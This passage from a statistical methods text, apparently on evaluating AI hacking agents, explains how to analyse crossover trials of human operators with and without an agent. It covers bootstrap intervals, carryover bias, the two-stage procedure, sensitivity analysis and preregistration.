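Estimating synergy combines two separate sets of data, 48 attempts by 24 people and, say, 96 runs by one agent. A bootstrap measures the combined uncertainty by resampling the results. The computer draws six operators with replacement from each group of six, so some can appear more than once and others not at all, and keeps each operator's two attempts together. Separately, it draws 48 runs with replacement from the 48 on each target. It then recalculates augmentation and synergy, and repeats the process 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the recalculated values for each measure is its 95% confidence interval.

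Resampling attempts individually would lose the correlation between an operator's two results and overestimate the standard error of augmentation as 14 points instead of 10. Resampling whole operators from groups of six is less inaccurate, but still makes standard errors about 9% too small. Resampling cannot show how results would differ on targets other than X and Y.

The synergy estimate is also biased downward, as described earlier, because it subtracts the larger of two noisy success rates. Good luck for either the operators or the agent can raise the larger rate, but bad luck for one doesn't lower it if the other's rate is higher. In the worked example, where solo attempts average 35% over both periods and the agent succeeds 50% of the time, the bias is only about half a percentage point. The bootstrap doesn't correct this bias, because it adds more random variation to both rates and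 again subtracts the larger.

It is safer to report two differences, team minus solo and team minus agent. Synergy is the smaller of the two, so a claim of positive synergy requires both to be clearly above zero. In the example, team minus solo is 28 points, with an interval from 8 to 48, and team minus agent is 13 points, with an interval from −9 to 35. The second interval includes zero, so the trial would show that people do better with the agent than alone, but not that the team does better than the agent alone.

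### The classical test for carryover

These intervals assume that carryover doesn't matter. The traditional way to check is to add up each operator's two results and compare the average totals between sequences. Every operator works once in each condition and once in each period, so augmentation and practice add the same amount to both totals. Only unequal carryover makes the expected totals differ:

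difference in totals = lambda_H − lambda_T

In the example, the totals are 0.30 + 0.71 = 1.01 and 0.55 + 0.40 = 0.95, so the difference is 0.06, or 6 points. The variance of one operator's total is 2s²(1 + r), and with N/2 operators in each sequence the variance of the difference is:

8s²(1 + r) / N

With N at 24, s² at 0.25 and r at 0.5, the standard error is 0.35, so the test has almost no chance of detecting a difference of 0.06. Senn (2020) explains in *Testing Times* that statisticians knew the test had low power, because it compares different people, and generally used a significance level of 10% instead of 5%. Even at that level, the example trial would give a significant result 10.5% of the time, compared with 10% if there were no carryover. The trial would need more than 5,000 operators to have an 80% chance of detecting the 0.06 difference.

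A higher correlation r between an operator's two results makes the crossover's estimate of augmentation more precise but the carryover test less precise. Researchers estimate augmentation by subtracting one result from the other, which removes lasting differences between operators, whereas they test for carryover by adding the two results, which counts those differences twice.

### The two-stage procedure

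In 1965, the statistician Grizzle proposed using the test to choose the analysis. If the test showed no significant carryover, researchers would analyse the full crossover. Otherwise, they would discard all second attempts and analyse the first attempts as a parallel-groups trial. This two-stage procedure became standard advice in medical statistics.

Freeman showed in 1989 that the procedure produces too many false positives. If the agent has no effect and there is no carryover, but stronger operators are assigned by chance to the team-then-solo sequence, their higher totals across both attempts can make the test signal carryover. The researchers then discard the second attempts and compare strong operators who had the agent with weak operators who didn't, so the difference in skill looks like augmentation. The full crossover analysis would have avoided this error because it compares each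 operator's attempts with and without the agent.

If r is 0.5 and there is neither augmentation nor carryover in the example trial, the first-attempt comparison would be significant in about 37% of the trials that fail the carryover test. Over all trials, the false-positive rate would be about 8% instead of 5%.

The procedure also helps little when carryover is real. If lambda_H and lambda_T differed by 20 points, the crossover estimate would be off by 10 points, and the test would detect the difference only 15% of the time. The procedure's 95% interval would contain the true augmentation about 83% of the time, the same as if the researchers had skipped the test.

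Senn, in *The controversy over the AB/BA design*, compares the carryover test to medical screening, which no statistician would accept without knowing how often it misses the disease or gives a false alarm. Suppose that, out of 100 trials like the example, 50 had a 20-point difference in carryover and 50 had no difference. The test would flag eight of the 50 trials with a difference and miss the other 42. It would also flag five of the 50 with no difference.

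Senn, D'Angelo and Potvin report in *Carry-over in cross-over trials in bioequivalence* that there is now general agreement that testing for carryover first is harmful in a plain crossover. Dwan and colleagues don't recommend the test either. But Senn (2022), in *Viewpoint*, complains that the procedure was still in use more than 30 years after Freeman's paper. *A double-blind placebo-controlled cross-over clinical trial of DONepezil In Posterior cortical atrophy*, a drug trial in people with a form of Alzheimer's disease, applied the same logic to each outcome separately. Scores taken just before each treatment period suggested carryover on a calculation test, so the researchers used only first-period results for that test, while using both periods for two others.

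Senn recommends a washout long enough for analysts to assume that little carryover remains, and calls this the only defence against carryover. The assumption is reasonable for a drug that leaves the body within days. Dwan and colleagues consider crossovers most suitable for treatments whose effects are reversible and short-lived, and they ask researchers to justify the assumption. What an operator learns about hacking is neither reversible nor short-lived, so a hacking trial can follow Senn's advice against the carryover test but can't rely on a washout instead.

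### Keeping the crossover despite carryover

Another line of argument accepts that some carryover exists and considers how much a trial can tolerate. Researchers who suspected carryover were often advised to use only first-period data. But Willan, in *Using the maximum test statistic in the two-period crossover clinical trial*, cites a 1986 proof that the full crossover still has more power if the carryover, as a proportion of the treatment effect, is less than

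2 − √(2(1 − r))

At r = 0.5 this equals 1. Shi and Ye's limits for behavioural carryover, given earlier, are the same rule in another form, because the estimate is off by half the carryover. Their general results don't require normally distributed outcomes, so they apply to pass-or-fail data such as whether a participant took her pills.

This argument applies only when carryover hides part of the benefit. In the worked example, lambda_H is larger than lambda_T, so carryover exaggerates the benefit. If the agent had no effect but the carryovers still differed by 6 points, the false positive rate of a one-sided test would rise from the intended 2.5% to nearly 5%.

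### Second attempts with the agent

The bias in estimated synergy depends on pi + lambda_H, which the classical test doesn't measure. Suppose practice adds 20 points to every second attempt and carryover is equal in both directions. The totals wouldn't differ, but estimated synergy would be at least 10 points too high if the agent outperforms lone operators and lambda_H isn't negative.

Researchers can estimate pi + lambda_H directly by subtracting the team success rate in the first period from the rate in the second. In the example, that is 71% − 55%, or 16 percentage points. But the two rates come from different groups of 12 operators, so the standard error is 20 points and the 95% interval runs from −24 to 56. A study would need about 300 operators to have an 80% chance of detecting a true value of 16 points.

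Correcting synergy by subtracting half of this estimate is equivalent to discarding the team attempts from the second period. Teams average 63% over both periods, and subtracting 8 points leaves 55%, their success rate in the first period. The correction lowers estimated synergy from 13 points to 5, the true value, but raises its standard error from 11 points to 15.

### First attempts as a check

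Using only first attempts also removes carryover from the estimate of augmentation. In the example, this gives 55% − 30% = 25 points, again the true value. The standard error is 20 points, twice that of the crossover, because the estimate uses half the attempts and compares different people.

Analysing only the first period lost less precision in Shi and Ye's HIV-prevention trial, where the standard error was 6.4 points for the first period and 4.3 for the full crossover. Those figures imply a correlation (r) of only about 0.1 between the two pass-or-fail results. If hacking results are as weakly correlated, the crossover adds less precision than the example suggests, and researchers lose less by analysing only first attempts.

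The first-attempt estimate should appear next to the crossover estimate whatever either one shows. Choosing between them after seeing the data would bring back the two-stage procedure, since the gap between them is exactly half the difference in totals:

crossover estimate − first-attempt estimate = (lambda_H − lambda_T) / 2, plus chance

In the example, the gap is 28 − 25 = 3 points, with a standard error of about 18. Close agreement between the two estimates is therefore as uninformative as a non-significant carryover test. A gap of 30 points wouldn't prove carryover either, but would be a good reason to check the logs for copied techniques or for operators who gave up when they lost the agent.

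### Putting carryover in the model

The advice given to software engineers differs from the advice given to medical researchers. Guidelines that Vegas and colleagues published in 2015 recommend a mixed model with a term for every threat to validity, including carryover. Frattini and colleagues reviewed 67 crossover experiments from papers that cite those guidelines. Two experiments (3%) included carryover in the model, six (9%) tested for it separately, and 17 (25%) only mentioned it as a limitation. The other 42 ignored it or claimed that the design had made it negligible. Frattini and colleagues expect the field as a whole to do no better, because everyone in their sample at least knew of the guidelines.

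The difficulty is partly due to small samples. The median experiment had 21 participants, slightly fewer than the example trial, so a separate carryover test would have been nearly useless in most experiments. Only three experiments had a washout period, and the reported lengths ranged from 30 minutes to a day.

However, the 3% figure makes research practice look worse than it is. About 39% of the experiments properly addressed the effect of sequence, which in a plain crossover leaves no room for a carryover term. A plain crossover produces only four averages, so a model with condition and period effects can include one more term, for either sequence or carryover. Both models fit the four averages perfectly, but they can give different answers. In the worked example, adding a sequence term leaves estimated augmentation at 28 points. Adding a carryover term that applies only to second attempts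 changes it to 25, the first-attempt estimate, and doubles the standard error.

Dwan and colleagues report that many statisticians see little value in adjusting for carryover, because the adjustment depends on untestable assumptions and makes the treatment estimate less precise. Balancing the sequences doesn't remove carryover, as the software guidelines state, and neither does adding a carryover term to the model. Designs with more sequences, such as Balaam's, provide information about carryover that a plain crossover lacks.

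### A sensitivity analysis

A study of 24 operators is too small to show how large the carryover is, so the researchers should report corrected results for a range of plausible values. Following the bias formulas given earlier, the corrections subtract half of (lambda_H − lambda_T) from the estimated augmentation of 28 points, and half of (pi + lambda_H) from the estimated synergy of 13 points. All figures in the table are percentage points.

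| Assumption | pi | lambda_H | lambda_T | Augmentation | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No practice or carryover | 0 | 0 | 0 | 28 | 13 |
| Practice only | 6 | 0 | 0 | 28 | 10 |
| True values in the example | 6 | 10 | 4 | 25 | 5 |
| Operators come to rely on the agent | 6 | 10 | −6 | 20 | 5 |
| Operators copy many techniques | 6 | 0 | 20 | 38 | 10 |
| Solo work teaches a lot about using the agent | 6 | 20 | 0 | 18 | 0 |

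Augmentation stays well above zero in every row, so we can conclude that the agent helps people without knowing the exact amount of carryover. The estimated size of augmentation does depend on carryover, and a developer with a safety threshold of 30 points would reach a different decision if operators had copied many techniques. Synergy ranges from 13 points to zero. Each row also has a chance error of about 20 points either way for augmentation and 22 for synergy.

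Shi and Ye suggest summarising such an analysis by its tipping point, the amount of bias that would make a significant result non-significant. Estimated augmentation has to exceed 20 points to be significant here, so the tipping point is a bias of 8 points, which would require lambda_H to exceed lambda_T by 16. Readers who find such a large difference implausible can accept that the agent helps. The synergy estimate wasn't significant to begin with, so it is more useful to report the value of pi + lambda_H that would reduce it to zero. This value is 26 points, well inside the interval of −24 to 56 from the team attempts.

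The range of assumptions matters more than the arithmetic. Researchers should set this range before the trial, using pilots and earlier experiments, because once they have the results they could easily pick values that support the conclusion they prefer. Logs can show which kinds of carryover occurred, but if ten operators reused the agent's commands, the logs can't show how many of them would have failed otherwise.

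A Bayesian analysis gives some values of lambda_H − lambda_T more weight than others. Senn notes that Freeman himself recommended a version of this approach by the statistician Andy Grieve. Suppose the researchers expect lambda_H − lambda_T to be around zero, with a standard deviation of 20 points. Combined with the example's results, this gives an augmentation of 27 points with a standard error of about 13, compared with 10 for the full crossover and 20 for first attempts alone. The increase over the full crossover's standard error accounts for possible carryover better than a test that usually finds none. But the size of that increase depends almost entirely on the researchers' expectation, so they should show how the result changes with a larger standard deviation for lambda_H − lambda_T.

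### What to preregister and report

Two of the 33 guidelines in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* are to register the protocol and analysis plan publicly before the trial, reporting every departure from it, and to name a single primary outcome. The example trial's primary outcome should therefore be augmentation rather than synergy, because the trial can estimate augmentation with less bias. Its plan could contain the following entries.

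| Decision | Entry in the plan |
|---|---|
| Primary outcome | Augmentation in the rate of full compromise within four hours |
| Main analysis | Average within-operator gain, with the four groups weighted equally |
| Synergy | Team minus solo and team minus agent, each with an interval |
| Agent runs | 48 per target, with the model version and rules on cheating |
| Carryover | No preliminary test; ranges for pi, lambda_H and lambda_T |
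| Checks | First attempts only; logistic mixed model |
| Rule-breaking | Everyone stays in the assigned sequence in the main analysis |
| Missing attempts | Mixed model with all available attempts |

Under the guidelines, researchers should also collect information on skill and experience with AI before assigning anyone, and document how they made the assignments. The listed robustness checks include learning, task order and changes to the AI system during the study, all of which can affect a crossover.

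More controversially, *Principles and Guidelines* recommends a threshold of p < 0.005 for new claims about the effects of AI, because early false positives could set a bad precedent. The example's 28-point augmentation, with a p-value of about 0.006, would narrowly miss this threshold. A crossover would need 84 operators instead of 49 to have an 80% chance of detecting a 20-point augmentation at this threshold. A strict threshold makes sense for a company advertising its agent, but someone judging whether the agent is dangerous should pay more attention to the top of the interval, 48 points, than to whether the result meets the threshold. The guidelines are also new, and their developers acknowledge that nobody has tested whether following them improves research.

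The CONSORT extension modifies 14 items of the standard reporting checklist. Dwan and colleagues want the title to identify the study as a randomised crossover, and the methods section to explain why the researchers chose that design and how they considered carryover. The sample-size calculation should use the variation within people. Dwan and colleagues cite a review of chronic pain treatment trials in which only 23 of 75 reports stated that the calculation had done this.

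A study should report how many operators started, finished and entered the analysis for each sequence and period, and why the others left. It should also report the success rate for each condition in each period, the average within-operator gain with its interval, and the table of paired outcomes. Dwan and colleagues also ask for the correlation between each person's results. Few hacking studies have used the same people twice, so even a rough published value for this correlation would help the next team decide how many operators to recruit.
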